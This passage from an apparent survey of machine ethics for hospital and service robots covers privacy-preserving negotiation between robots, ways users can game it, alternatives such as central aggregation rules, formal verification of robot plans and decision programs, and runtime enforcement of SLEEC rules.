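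In the airport example, Alice's grades are 3 for injury, 2 for old age and 5 for an emergency.

| Round | Sender | Conditions disclosed | Receiver's score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's robot | Elderly | 2 − 3 = −1 | Reject |
| 2 | Alice's robot | Injured | Not above 0 by Bob's grades | Reject |
| 3 | Bob's robot | Elderly, boarding emergency | 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 | Accept |

Memon and colleagues print the first score as 2 − 4 = −2, apparently because they used Alice's hospital grade for injury, but her robot rejects the offer either way.

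Bob's robot could have revealed less. His emergency alone scores 5 − 3 = 2, so if his robot had disclosed it first, Alice's robot would have accepted without learning his age. But his robot has no access to Alice's grades, so it cannot predict which fact will lead her robot to accept. The order of disclosure limits what the robots reveal but does not guarantee that they reveal as little as possible.

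### Who gives way

In these disputes all the grades count in favour of a claim, so disclosing another condition never lowers its score. If a robot would give way on learning everything about the other user, it will therefore do so at some point in the negotiation, unless the other robot gives way first. This leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Bob's robot would give way | Bob's robot would not |
|---|---|---|
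| **Alice's robot would give way** | The first robot to make a good enough offer wins | Bob goes first |
| **Alice's robot would not** | Alice goes first | No agreement |

In the top left case, each user wants the other to have the lift, but who goes first depends on which robot happens to start. Suppose that Alice gives old age a 5 and injury a 1, while Bob does the reverse. If Bob's robot makes the first offer, Alice's robot accepts it and Bob goes first. If Alice's robot starts, Alice goes first.

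A central program with both profiles could work out the same table in one step. The advantage of negotiating is privacy, since each user's grades stay in her own robot and an early agreement leaves some of her conditions undisclosed. The other robot can still learn a little about her grades from the offers her robot rejects.

### What happened in the tests

Memon and colleagues ran the software on two TurtleBot 4s, which are small wheeled research robots. They formed all 45 possible pairs from their ten invented users, and each pair negotiated four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario.

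The robots reached agreement in 140 of the 180 airport runs (77.8 percent) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73.3 percent). Every repetition gave the same result, so they agreed in 35 of the 45 pairs at the airport and 33 of the 45 at the hospital. In the remaining pairs, neither user's profile favoured giving way. The robots then fall back on first come, first served or a similar rule, and the robot that loses can wait or find another route.

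All the results matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles. This shows that the software follows its rule correctly, but not that people would accept the decisions. The agreement rate also depends on the invented users, and would be higher if their profiles were more generous.

The published profiles of two of the users, fuller versions of Alice and Bob, show how close a decision can be. In these profiles, Alice is pregnant as well as injured. The totals below assume that each condition activates the disposition closest to it, for example that "pre-natal care" activates "general medical needs".

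| Scenario | Grades used | Alice's claim | Bob's claim | Does this user's robot give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Alice's | 13 | 10 | No |
| Airport | Bob's | 9 | 14 | No |
| Hospital | Alice's | 17 | 16 | No |
| Hospital | Bob's | 14 | 13 | Yes |

These totals fit the reported results of no agreement at the airport and a win for Alice in the hospital. She wins by one point, and only after her robot has disclosed all five of her conditions, including her pregnancy and emotional distress. Gradual disclosure therefore did not protect her privacy in this case. Her pregnancy counts twice, as a pregnancy and as a medical need, and without the second entry Bob's robot would not have given way.

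Negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than a second, which is short compared with waiting for a lift. The researchers also tested larger, randomly generated profiles with up to 300 dispositions. The time depended mainly on how many conditions held for each user, because each one can add another network exchange. It grew roughly in line with the number of rounds. On the robots, profiles with 100 dispositions took about 1 second on average when a tenth of the conditions held and 11.5 seconds when all of them did. Using an external computer roughly halved these times. The fictional users had at most eight conditions each, so speed is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

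### One robot, two users

Reichert and colleagues adapted the method for a single robot that has to choose between people, and they call this version self-negotiation. The robot makes an offer on behalf of one user, scores it by the other user's grades, and then swaps the users' roles.

In their example, a robot in a shopping centre is guiding a woman, again called Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for help getting to the pharmacy. Three of their grades matter:

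| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

Using Alice's grades, her claim scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2. Using Bob's grades, Alice's claim scores 5 + 3 = 8 and Bob's scores 4. Alice's claim scores higher with both sets of grades, so the robot continues to the bathroom.

The person who interrupts always makes the first offer, so the robot begins by putting forward Bob's age. This scores 2 − 7 = −5 by Alice's grades, so the robot rejects it on her behalf. It then puts forward Alice's child, which scores 5 − 4 = 1 by Bob's grades, and accepts it on his behalf without needing to mention Alice's urgency.

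The order of disclosure matters more here than in RobEthiChor. If the robot had offered Alice's urgency first, the score would have been 3 − 4 = −1. Under the published rule, a side with no more conditions to disclose quits. Bob has none left, so the negotiation would end before the robot mentioned the child. Alice would still keep the robot under first come, first served, but a person who interrupted with a strong claim could lose this way. RobEthiChor's empty offers prevent this.

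It is also unclear why one robot needs to negotiate with itself, since it already holds both profiles and could compare 7 with 2 and 8 with 4. Gradual disclosure protects nobody's privacy when the same robot has all the data. Reichert and colleagues say that the step-by-step procedure makes decisions easier to explain, but the four totals would explain this decision just as well.

The simulated robot was a TIAGo, which has wheels and an arm. In the speed tests mentioned earlier, response time grew nearly linearly with the number of conditions and dispositions. Most decisions took 1 to 1.6 seconds, but about one second of that was spent starting the software that holds the second user's data, so the negotiation itself was very quick.

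### Overstating a claim

Both systems rely on people to describe their own condition honestly. In the fuller version of the hospital dispute between Alice and Bob, if Bob falsely ticks "crowd stress" in the app, his claim rises from 13 to 14 by his own grades. That ties with Alice's claim, so his robot no longer gives way. By Alice's grades, his claim rises from 16 to 19 and exceeds her 17, so her robot now gives way.

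Airports may already have this problem. Rogelberg (2024) reported that Barry Biffle, the head of the American budget airline Frontier, had complained of "massive, rampant abuse" of wheelchair assistance. According to *Able-Bodied Travelers Are Faking Disabilities to Skip Airport Lines* (Small, 2025), one flight from Guadalajara left late because 25 passengers needed wheelchairs to board, and most of them walked off unaided. Disabled travellers dispute such accounts. Wheelchair Travel's *Airline Industry Insider Calls Disabled Flyers a “Four-Wheeled Problem”* describes the "Jetway Jesus" story, in which passengers miraculously recover during the flight, as a lie. Someone who can walk off a plane may still be unable to walk a kilometre through a terminal, so the number of passengers who walk off unaided does not show how many requests were false.

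As a safeguard, Reichert and colleagues limit their robot to recognizing predefined kinds of emergency. The robot also requires proof of some emergencies, such as a boarding pass for a late flight, and detects others with its sensors, though a boarding pass cannot prove crowd stress. Beyond these checks, the researchers assume a cooperative environment and leave deliberate deception to future work.

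One proposal for future work is to assign probabilities to claims that nobody can verify. If Alice's robot assigned a 50 percent probability to Bob's crowd stress being real, it could count half of her grade of 3. His claim would then score 17.5, which still beats 17. The robot would have to put the probability at one third or less to resist the false claim, but that threshold would also fail many people whose crowd stress is real. Asking for a medical certificate would work better but would sacrifice much of the privacy that negotiation is meant to protect.

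People can also misstate their ethics. Reichert and colleagues argue that the system does not favour selfish users, because each user's grades apply to everyone equally. But a user knows her own condition when she chooses the grades. If she gives a 5 to every disposition that helps her and a 0 to all the others, no other claim can score higher than hers, and her robot will never give way.

The table of four outcomes shows that this strategy never makes her less likely to get the lift. She goes first if the other robot would give way. Otherwise, first come, first served applies, whereas an honest profile might have made her yield. A user who only wants the lift therefore has no reason to fill in the profile honestly. Most people may not bother to cheat to save a few minutes, but a company that sells robots might do it for them by supplying a default profile that rarely makes the robot give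 way. If every company did this, the fallback rule would decide almost every dispute.

### Generous users and people without a robot

An honest and generous user can lose disputes repeatedly. If Tom gives low grades to his own conditions and high grades to everyone else's, R1 will let almost every other robot go first. Tom chose to accept a delay, but probably not to miss physiotherapy three days in a row. Neither system takes earlier disputes into account, and both delete the data that would show a pattern.

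Researchers have proposed a way to settle repeated disputes without money. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users earn tokens called karma by letting others have a resource, and spend them when they need it themselves. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives an example with three cars that meet in pairs. In each of three encounters, the car whose driver is in a hurry bids six tokens and the other bids three or fewer, so each car goes first once, when it matters most to its driver.

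Tokens would compensate Tom for his patience and give users a reason not to claim urgency every time. But a patient with plenty of tokens could outbid someone in pain, and a person in hospital for one afternoon has little chance to earn any. Tokens might work best as a replacement for first come, first served when negotiation fails. That rule decides about a quarter of the tested pairs, and it ignores both users' needs and values. It also favours whoever can arrive early, which disadvantages people who move slowly.

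People with no robot and no profile have no part in the negotiation. While the two robots at the lift compare Tom's condition with the visitor's, a man on crutches may be waiting behind them, and their agreement could leave him standing for longer. Even on the ward, it is not always clear whom a robot represents. RobEthiChor models one user per robot, so it does not specify whose profile R2 should use when carrying medicine for Mara and five other patients.

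A shared rule could protect the man on crutches, for example by requiring robots to let anyone waiting on foot go first. But the hospital would have to write that rule in advance, and negotiation was supposed to supplement such rules.

### More than two parties

RobEthiChor handles only two robots at a time. Reichert and colleagues suggest that a robot could deal with several people by running a separate negotiation for each pair and combining the results. They mention one difficult case in which several people who interrupt agree on who should go first, but the person already being served disagrees.

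A worse problem can arise with only three people. Suppose Iris is injured, Otto is elderly and Pia has a small child, and they all want the same lift. Iris would give way to elderly people but not to parents. Otto would give way to parents but not to injured people. Pia would give way to injured people but not to elderly people. In pairs, Otto goes before Iris, Pia goes before Otto, and Iris goes before Pia. These results form a circle, so they cannot determine who goes first, even though each person's views are consistent.

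*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* sets out a research agenda with three challenges: uncertainty about people's preferences, conflicts between values that have no common measure, and negotiation among many parties. Its main example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people living nearby. The paper also raises the questions of how people affected only indirectly can take part without slowing decisions too much, and how a system can learn from feedback without letting anyone manipulate it.

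The agenda offers no solutions yet. It is partly a criticism of the group's earlier system, RobEthiChor, which adds all of a user's grades together. The agenda instead calls for negotiation that does not reduce privacy, fairness and sustainability to a single score. It also treats choices about the procedure, such as who takes part and what they must disclose, as ethical choices.

The agenda also calls for records of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each decision, so that people can check it later. This conflicts with an existing safeguard in RobEthiChor, whose robots destroy the offers when a negotiation ends. Destroying them protects Alice's medical information, but it also means that she could not prove that Bob had lied or that her robot had made a mistake. The system could perhaps store each user's part of the record on that user's phone and retrieve it only if somebody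 complains.

### Negotiation or a central rule

The main alternative to negotiation is to collect everyone's preferences and let a central program combine them. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) describes this as preference aggregation and compares it to an election in which a voting rule picks the winner. The paper warns that combining preferences alone may produce a result that violates ethical principles or safety constraints, and proposes methods to keep preferences from overriding those principles. Negotiation can have the same problem, since two robots can agree on something that harms a third person.

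A central rule, such as adding both users' scores, nearly always gives an answer. In the airport dispute that ended without agreement, Alice's claim would total 13 + 9 = 22 and Bob's 10 + 14 = 24, so Bob would go first. Adding scores also avoids the circle, because every claim gets one total and the highest wins.

But even if people's grades are comparable, adding them up rewards exaggeration more than negotiation does. If Alice raised her grade for injured people from 2 to 5, her claim would score 16 by her grades, and she would go first, by a total of 25 to 24. In a negotiation, she could refuse to yield, but raising her grade would not get her the lift, because her grades don't affect whether Bob's robot gives way.

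Scaling everyone's grades to the same overall size limits this. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales the weights stakeholders give to aspects of a transplant policy this way before averaging them. In the earlier example, Mara gives a 5 only to the camera and Tom gives all three dispositions a 5. After scaling, Mara's weight for the camera is 1 and each of Tom's weights is about 0.58. People can still put all their weight on whatever helps them most.

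Choosing the option with the largest sum of benefits can also sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. In one of their examples, three equal groups choose between proposals to reduce the cost of a medical visit. One proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saves each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201) because one very small factor greatly reduces a product. When the two rules disagreed, the study's participants strongly preferred the option with the higher product as a compromise. They were judging waiting times, costs and similar benefits, and it is unclear whether they would feel the same about conflicting moral views.

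Central rules can also consider stakeholders' reasons. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy, a moral adviser for machines that contains a model of each stakeholder's norms. Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter, then whether their combined norms do. It applies a rule about whose view takes precedence only if both steps fail. RobEthiChor's robots, by contrast, exchange facts about their users but no arguments about how much those facts should count.

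Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, question whether a population needs a single agreement. They argue that negotiation between individuals scales poorly and that one central consensus may represent nobody well. Instead, people state how far they are willing to move from their own values, and software forms groups whose members can all accept a common position. This would suit decisions that different groups can make separately. For example, one bay on the ward could allow cameras while another bans them, which would protect Mara from being outvoted by patients who don't mind cameras. It would not help decide who uses the lift first, because the groups would have to share that decision.

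Negotiation therefore makes most sense between strangers whose robots belong to different owners, since neither owner has to hand over a profile. R1 and R2 belong to the same hospital, which already holds its patients' records and where the same people will compete for the same lift every day. The hospital could publish a central rule for its own patients, let them comment on it and track who has been waiting. It would still need some form of negotiation for the visitor in the robot wheelchair, and would have to decide how much to trust what her robot discloses.

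## Verifying plans and decision programs before the mission

Before the robots start work, the hospital can check three things. The first is whether the plan satisfies the specification, for example by keeping R1's camera off around Mara. The second is whether the program that chooses between plans follows the stated order of preferences, so that it never picks plan A when plan B ranks higher. The third is whether the specification matches what people want. A specification that puts Mara's sleep first would fail this check if she cared more about getting her medicine on time.

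Engineers use "verification" for checking plans and programs, and "validation" for checking the specification. Dennis and Fisher describe verification as checking whether engineers have built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they have built the correct system. Model checking and other formal methods can verify a plan or program relative to a model of the robots and their surroundings. These methods can't establish what Mara wants, so evidence of that has to come from her.

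### A rule for Mara's door

One rule from the ward mission was that whenever R2 is about to enter Mara's room, she is awake:

G((¬(R2 in m) ∧ X(R2 in m)) → awake)

Suppose R2 checks a bedside sensor once, when it collects the medicine. In the engineers' model, Mara can fall asleep or wake up at any moment. A model checker could then return this trace, a sequence of moments that breaks the rule:

| Moment | Where R2 is | Mara | R2's record of Mara |
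|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pharmacy | Awake | Awake |
| 1 | Corridor | Awake | Awake |
| 2 | Corridor | Asleep | Awake |
| 3 | Outside her door | Asleep | Awake |
| 4 | In her room | Asleep | Awake |

The rule fails at moment 3, when R2 is about to go in and Mara is asleep. R2's record has been wrong since moment 2, so the cause is an old sensor reading. Moment 3 is the last chance to correct the record. If the engineers make R2 check again at the door, no trace breaks the rule, provided the sensor has no delay. With a delay of one moment, Mara could fall asleep at moment 3 and R2 would still go in.

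A robot that never enters the room also obeys this rule, so the engineers should check "F delivered" as well. That property fails because Mara may sleep all afternoon while R2 waits outside. R2 could call the nurse after ten minutes, but the property would then hold only if the model assumes that she answers and can deliver the medicine.

The second trace might also show that the specification is wrong. If Mara has to take the medicine at a fixed time, a doctor who sees R2 waiting outside may want an exception to the rule. Someone has to decide whether each trace reveals a fault in the design, the specification or the model.

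The result also depends on whether the property is about Mara or about R2's belief about her. If the engineers replaced "awake" with "R2 believes that Mara is awake", the original design would pass, because R2 did believe it.

### Checking a program that chooses between plans

Properties about beliefs help test whether a program makes sensible choices given the information it has. The model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) can check them in programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Here a belief is a piece of information the program stores, a desire is a long-term aim, and an intention is an aim it is currently pursuing. AJPF adds an operator B, for "the program believes", to linear temporal logic.

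Many model checkers search a separate model of a program, which may differ from the program itself. AJPF can run the actual program and explore every path it could take. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this checks the code that will run during operation, and that it does not slow the robot down because it happens beforehand.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the decision program of their unmanned aircraft, the one that turned left when its brakes failed. They wrote the program in Ethan, which they created by adding ranked ethical concerns to an existing language. They based the brake failure and two other scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

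In one of the other scenarios, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It can land in a field with people, in a field with overhead power lines or on an empty public road. The field with people has the gravest possible violation, at rank 5. The other two sites both risk damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4, but the power lines add a rank 3 risk of hitting objects on the ground, so the aircraft chooses the road.

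In the remaining scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming after the unmanned aircraft has turned. The planner then offers three alternatives:

| Plan | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Breaking the 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

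The program turns left and, if the intruder follows, returns to base.

Dennis and colleagues verified only the intruder scenario. In their model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any plan might succeed or fail. They checked one property for each ethical concern. For a collision with an aircraft, φ₄, it was:

G(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The program may choose a plan that it believes risks hitting an aircraft only if it believes every other untried plan does too. The properties for less serious concerns also let it choose a plan over alternatives with more serious violations. All four properties held. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

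These four properties are weaker than the full ethical policy. A program that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, although the policy ranks the landing lower for its two extra violations. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the program always chooses the most ethical plan. They also had to add beliefs to the program solely for the check, which they considered undesirable because such additions can affect how a program runs.

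### From a verified program to the right preferences

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a program that controlled a real robot. A small humanoid robot had to stop a person, played by a second robot, from walking towards a dangerous object. The program simulated the results of each available action and compared them using Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but did not recommend them for real use.

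For the verification, the researchers replaced the simulation with every possible combination of comparison results. One property they checked was that the robot accepts more danger to itself only if the alternative is worse for the person or for carrying out an order. When the robot had two plans to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each check took less than a minute.

Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they think it is possible to prove that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". A verified R2 could therefore still wake Mara because of a faulty sensor.

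The proof also assumes that the reasons are good. Dennis and Fisher later wrote that this work verified that the program followed the chosen preferences but "did **not** validate" whether those preferences matched the values of the people concerned.

Dennis and Fisher recommend checking specific scenarios in which the right action is clear, as well as asking people to approve the values. They think approval alone is not enough because many people might have missed the problem that kept the smart home from evacuating at night. For the smart home, the property was that it always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. For the aircraft, they checked every combination of available landing sites to make sure it used a public road only when there was no empty field.

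A nurse could write similar cases for the ward, such as "if there is a fire alarm, R2 does not wait for Mara to wake up". Engineers could also translate the formal properties into ordinary language, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests, so that patients and staff can check them. These checks would give the hospital some evidence that the specification is right, but only for the cases people think of.

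### Translating multi-robot missions into UPPAAL

A mission can be flawed even when its decision program is good. The robots might have to deliver a meal before anyone has collected it, or two robots might each wait for the other. Galvão's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Brasília, *Uma abordagem para verificação de missões multi-robôs em alto nível no UPPAAL*, presents software that translates MutRoSe missions into a form that can reveal such mistakes.

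UPPAAL is a model checker for networks of timed automata. Each automaton is a graph of locations, with transitions between them, and it can use clocks and exchange signals with other automata. The translation works as follows:

1. Each method of doing a task becomes an automaton, with the method's actions as locations.
2. Preconditions and required robot capabilities become guards, which are conditions that must hold before a transition can happen.
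3. The effects of an action become changes to variables, such as whether a robot has the food.
4. The tree of mission goals becomes another automaton, which starts the tasks in the right order and ends in success or failure.

Engineers can then write queries to check whether p holds in every reachable state ("A[] p"), whether some path leads to p ("E<> p"), or whether q eventually follows whenever p holds ("p --> q").

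Galvão tested three hospital missions. In all three, UPPAAL found no deadlock and at least one path to success. Other queries tested the order of tasks and the possibility of failure:

| Mission | Query in words | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering food | If the mission is complete, the robot has collected the food | True | Delivery comes after collection |
| Collecting dirty dishes | The mission can fail | False | No task could fail with the chosen settings |
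| Delivering equipment | The robots reach the next goal only if their attempt to get the object succeeded | False | They may recharge a battery and continue |

Galvão expected the last query to fail, because recharging is an accepted alternative in that mission. Each query took two milliseconds or less.

One query for the food mission may have passed without testing anything. The query was "not manipulation --> fetch_deliver_0_failed", which means that if no robot can handle objects, this method of delivery eventually fails. But Galvão explains another result by saying that the robots had all the required capabilities. If both queries used the same settings, "not manipulation" was never true, so the query would have passed whether or not the delivery failed. Engineers can guard against this by first checking that the condition can occur, here with "E<> not manipulation".

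The food mission also has a variable for whether the patient can take the food, which an engineer could use to check that a robot never relies on a patient who cannot. But the translation leaves out MutRoSe's records about individual patients, so someone has to set this variable by hand.

MutRoSe has no timing constraints, so the automata have no clocks and this method cannot check the ward's 45-minute deadline. It also does not translate goals that robots pursue in parallel. Of the seven missions Galvão tried, two produced inconsistent models and one contained syntax errors. The translation therefore needs checking before anyone relies on a result.

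### Querying a mission for missing safeguards

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on ethical control of military robots, including robots that might use lethal force. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) want human commanders to understand a mission well enough to take responsibility for it. Their missions consist of goals written in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which software can translate into several programming languages.

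A goal can have three exits. "Succeed" usually leads to the next goal, "fail" means that the vehicle cannot recover, and "constraint" means that continuing would violate an ethical constraint. On the ward, R2 would take the "fail" exit if its motor broke, and the hospital could then send a technician. If Mara was asleep, R2 would take the "constraint" exit, and the hospital could ask it to wait.

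The researchers check missions with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. Theirs includes missions, goals, vehicles and constraints. The relation "canExecute" links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and "canIdentify" links it to a constraint whose violation it can predict. Logical rules define what a valid mission must contain.

For the ward, an engineer could look for missing safeguards with a query in SPARQL, a standard language for such data. Apart from "canIdentify", the names here are made up for the example:

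```
SELECT ?goal ?vehicle ?constraint WHERE {
  ?goal assignedTo ?vehicle .
  ?goal hasConstraint ?constraint .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?vehicle canIdentify ?constraint }
}
```

The query lists every goal whose robot has no recorded ability to recognize one of the goal's constraints. For example, if R2 has no access to the bedside sensor, the result could be "deliver medicine, R2, do not wake Mara". The engineer could give R2 access or assign the errand to the nurse.

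If the query returns nothing, every assigned robot has the necessary abilities on record, though the records could be wrong. According to Brutzman and colleagues, their ontology can validate that the robots comply with a mission's constraints in every possible execution. But the model doesn't include the conditions that signal an imminent violation, so developers have to describe them in text and diagrams. The proof therefore assumes that R2 can recognize when Mara is asleep, which is probably the hardest part of respecting her wish.

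The ontology language, OWL, can also hide mistakes. It treats missing information as unknown, not false. If every goal must have a suitable vehicle but one goal has none assigned, software may infer that an unnamed vehicle exists instead of reporting an error. It may also infer that two names refer to the same vehicle. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these problems. The example query avoids the first problem because "NOT EXISTS" treats a missing record as false.

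### Checking a robot's design against SLEEC rules

Once engineers have a design for a robot, they can check whether it would obey its SLEEC rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe how to do this with RoboChart, a language for drawing the design of a robot's software. A tool translates the drawing into tock-CSP, the notation already used for the rules. A model checker then searches for behaviour that the design allows but the rules forbid, such as letting too much time pass.

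The comparison treats measures, such as temperature, differently from the robot's actions. A rule that depends on the temperature does not require the robot to have a thermometer, because the robot could get the reading from elsewhere.

Their example is a design for the home-care robot ALMI that gives too much priority to finishing the current task. Rule R3 requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of a fall, unless the person does not assent. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when its user falls, and the relevant part of the trace is:

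```
HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock,
AbandonFetchingIngredients, tock, tock,
humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport
```

Each "tock" is a minute, so the robot calls after five minutes. It takes three minutes to abandon its task and another two to make the call. Saving one minute at either stage would satisfy the rule in this case. A better repair might be to let the robot call while it is still carrying the ingredients. The trace also shows that the robot checks for assent only at the end, although it could ask the person as soon as it detects the fall.

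After the engineers change the design, they can run the check again. Other tools can then generate code from the verified drawing, which reduces the risk that a programmer will introduce a new mistake. But the check can't correct a bad rule, such as the original R3, which banned calling for an unconscious person.

### State explosion

The main technical obstacle to model checking is state explosion, in which the number of states can grow exponentially as engineers add robots, people or choices. In the humanoid robot's program, comparing two plans on one measure has three possible results, because either plan may be better or they may be equal. With three measures, such as danger to the person, there are 3³ = 27 combinations for each pair of plans. Three plans make three pairs, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations before counting the program's other inputs.

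After a week, Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt to verify the three-plan version. They then added assumptions that ruled out inconsistent comparisons. For example, if plan 1 is safer than plan 2 and plan 2 is safer than plan 3, plan 1 must be safer than plan 3. This reduced the search enough for verification to finish, but the model still had 1,708,076 states, and each of the three main properties took 64 to 76 hours to verify.

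The assumptions also changed one result. Without them, AJPF quickly found cases in which the program chose no plan because the comparisons formed a circle. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that their measures cannot produce such a circle, which seems reasonable for distances in a room. The same assumption would be a poor one for the three people at the lift, whose robots' pairwise decisions did form a circle.

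The number of combinations to check grows exponentially, so faster computers help only a little. If ten patients each have five true-or-false conditions, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Engineers can leave out details that do not affect a property, or verify a small decision program separately from the rest of the robot. Statistical checking, as with the nurse's fatigue, can handle larger models but does not guarantee the result.

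### People who do not behave like the model

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models an earlier experiment in which small wheeled robots represented two people heading for a hole, and another robot tried to divert them. The model places the people and the robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person has a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot can reach any square.

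| Result | Physical robots | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person avoids the hole | About 58% | 100% |
| Both people avoid the hole | 9% | About 28% |

The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the crude grid, on which the robot could move much faster than in reality. The simulated people also moved differently from the robots in the experiment, which headed steadily for the hole.

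Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also verified the decision program separately, by giving it four possible actions with every combination of four bad outcomes. The program always followed the intended priorities, which put people before the robot. Yet in the grid model, one of the two people fell into the hole about 72 percent of the time. The robot always moved first to a far corner near its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger, and afterwards the hole was in the way. Each choice was correct given what the robot could predict, but the robot looked only one action ahead.

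The later experiment with humanoid robots also used a simple model of people. The robot playing the person stopped whenever the other robot came within half a metre, whereas a real person might walk around it. On the ward, a model in which Mara is always in bed, either asleep or awake, would not show what happens if she gets up and meets R1 in the corridor. Engineers can let the simulated Mara do more, but each added action increases the number of states.

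### Learned components

Verification is harder still when part of the robot learns from data. Dennis and Fisher write that current methods may be unable to formally verify systems that learn ethics purely from data, although engineers can test them. If a system learns explicit rules or rankings, engineers can verify those with existing techniques.

Another option is to have an unverified component propose plans and a verified program choose between them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan this way, because the planning or learning methods that an aircraft might need in unusual situations are hard to verify. On the ward, a language model could propose the plans and a small program could choose the best one.

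The guarantee would then depend on correct labels. If the language model described plan A as camera-free, the program would choose it over plan B, and R1 would film Mara. The proof would still be valid, because the program would have followed its ranking. A separate check could catch this mistake by looking up which robots have cameras, but a label such as "respects the patient's dignity" is harder to confirm.

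Learning can also change the preferences themselves. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that adapts to its users could re-verify its ethics against standard scenarios and raise an alert if the new preferences conflict with them. The hospital could do this whenever R2 updates Tom's profile. A check like the one for the intruder scenario would take less than half a minute, but one like the three-plan check would take about three days, and Tom might have left the hospital by then.

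## Enforcing the specification and handing control to people during the mission

Checks run before the mission cover only the people, facts and rules that engineers knew about at the time. During the mission, a new patient may arrive, Tom may hurt his ankle, Mara may change her mind about cameras, and the hospital may add a rule about visitors. For this reason, *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* proposes that designers leave "empty slots" in a system for ethical reasoning that can only happen later.

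Software then has to act on the new information while the robots work. A monitor could report that R1 is filming a patient who has refused, but only after the filming has started. Runtime enforcement also changes what the robot does.

### A control loop around the robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* gives the fullest account of SLEEC@run.time, which enforces SLEEC rules on a working robot. Martina De Sanctis and five co-authors built it around a standard control loop known as MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared store of knowledge:

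1. The monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions. For example, 27°C becomes "the room is too warm", because the threshold is 26°C.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rules on the current conditions to see which ones apply.
3. The rules that apply produce obligations, such as "close the door".
4. The executor translates each obligation into tasks. The robot carries these out in place of whatever it had planned.

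The rules take the form of an abstract state machine, the step-by-step model described earlier. A rule with two exceptions becomes a chain of tests that starts when the rule's trigger holds. If the first exception does not hold, the rule's basic obligation applies. If only the first exception holds, its obligation applies instead, and if both hold, the second exception's obligation applies. An exception therefore counts only if all earlier exceptions hold, as in Troquard and colleagues' interpretation.

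If no rule applies, the robot follows its plan. A rule can add an action to the plan, such as closing the door before a training session, or block an action. For example, if someone asks for a patient's medical data and the patient has not consented, the robot must withhold the data and explain why.

The enforcer only evaluates conditions and does not inspect each action that the robot proposes. None of the conditions in the published rules describes what the robot is about to do. To stop R1 at Mara's door, engineers would have to add "R1 is about to enter" or "R1 is at the door" as a condition the monitor can read.

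De Sanctis and her co-authors divide the robot's possible situations into three regions. In the "ethics-respectful" region, no rule applies. In the "ethics-critical" region, at least one rule applies and the robot can still put things right by meeting its obligations. In the "ethics-disregarding" region, the robot can't put things right, for example because nobody wrote the necessary rule. The enforcer can't distinguish a missing rule from the ethics-respectful region, because no rule applies in either case. If the hospital has no rule about filming visitors, the enforcer classifies R1's behaviour as respectful even while it films them.

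### Rules for a rehabilitation robot

In the test scenario, a humanoid robot works in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, where it guides their exercises, delivers meals and reads health data from their smartwatches. The researchers wrote nine rules for it and revised them after interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. All four worked in fields related to computer science, and no patients or nurses took part.

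The interviews changed several rules. One expert suggested a new rule that the robot encourages patients who complain of tiredness during exercise, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. Two experts thought the rule on sharing medical data protected the patient's autonomy, while another considered it simply a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the second view.

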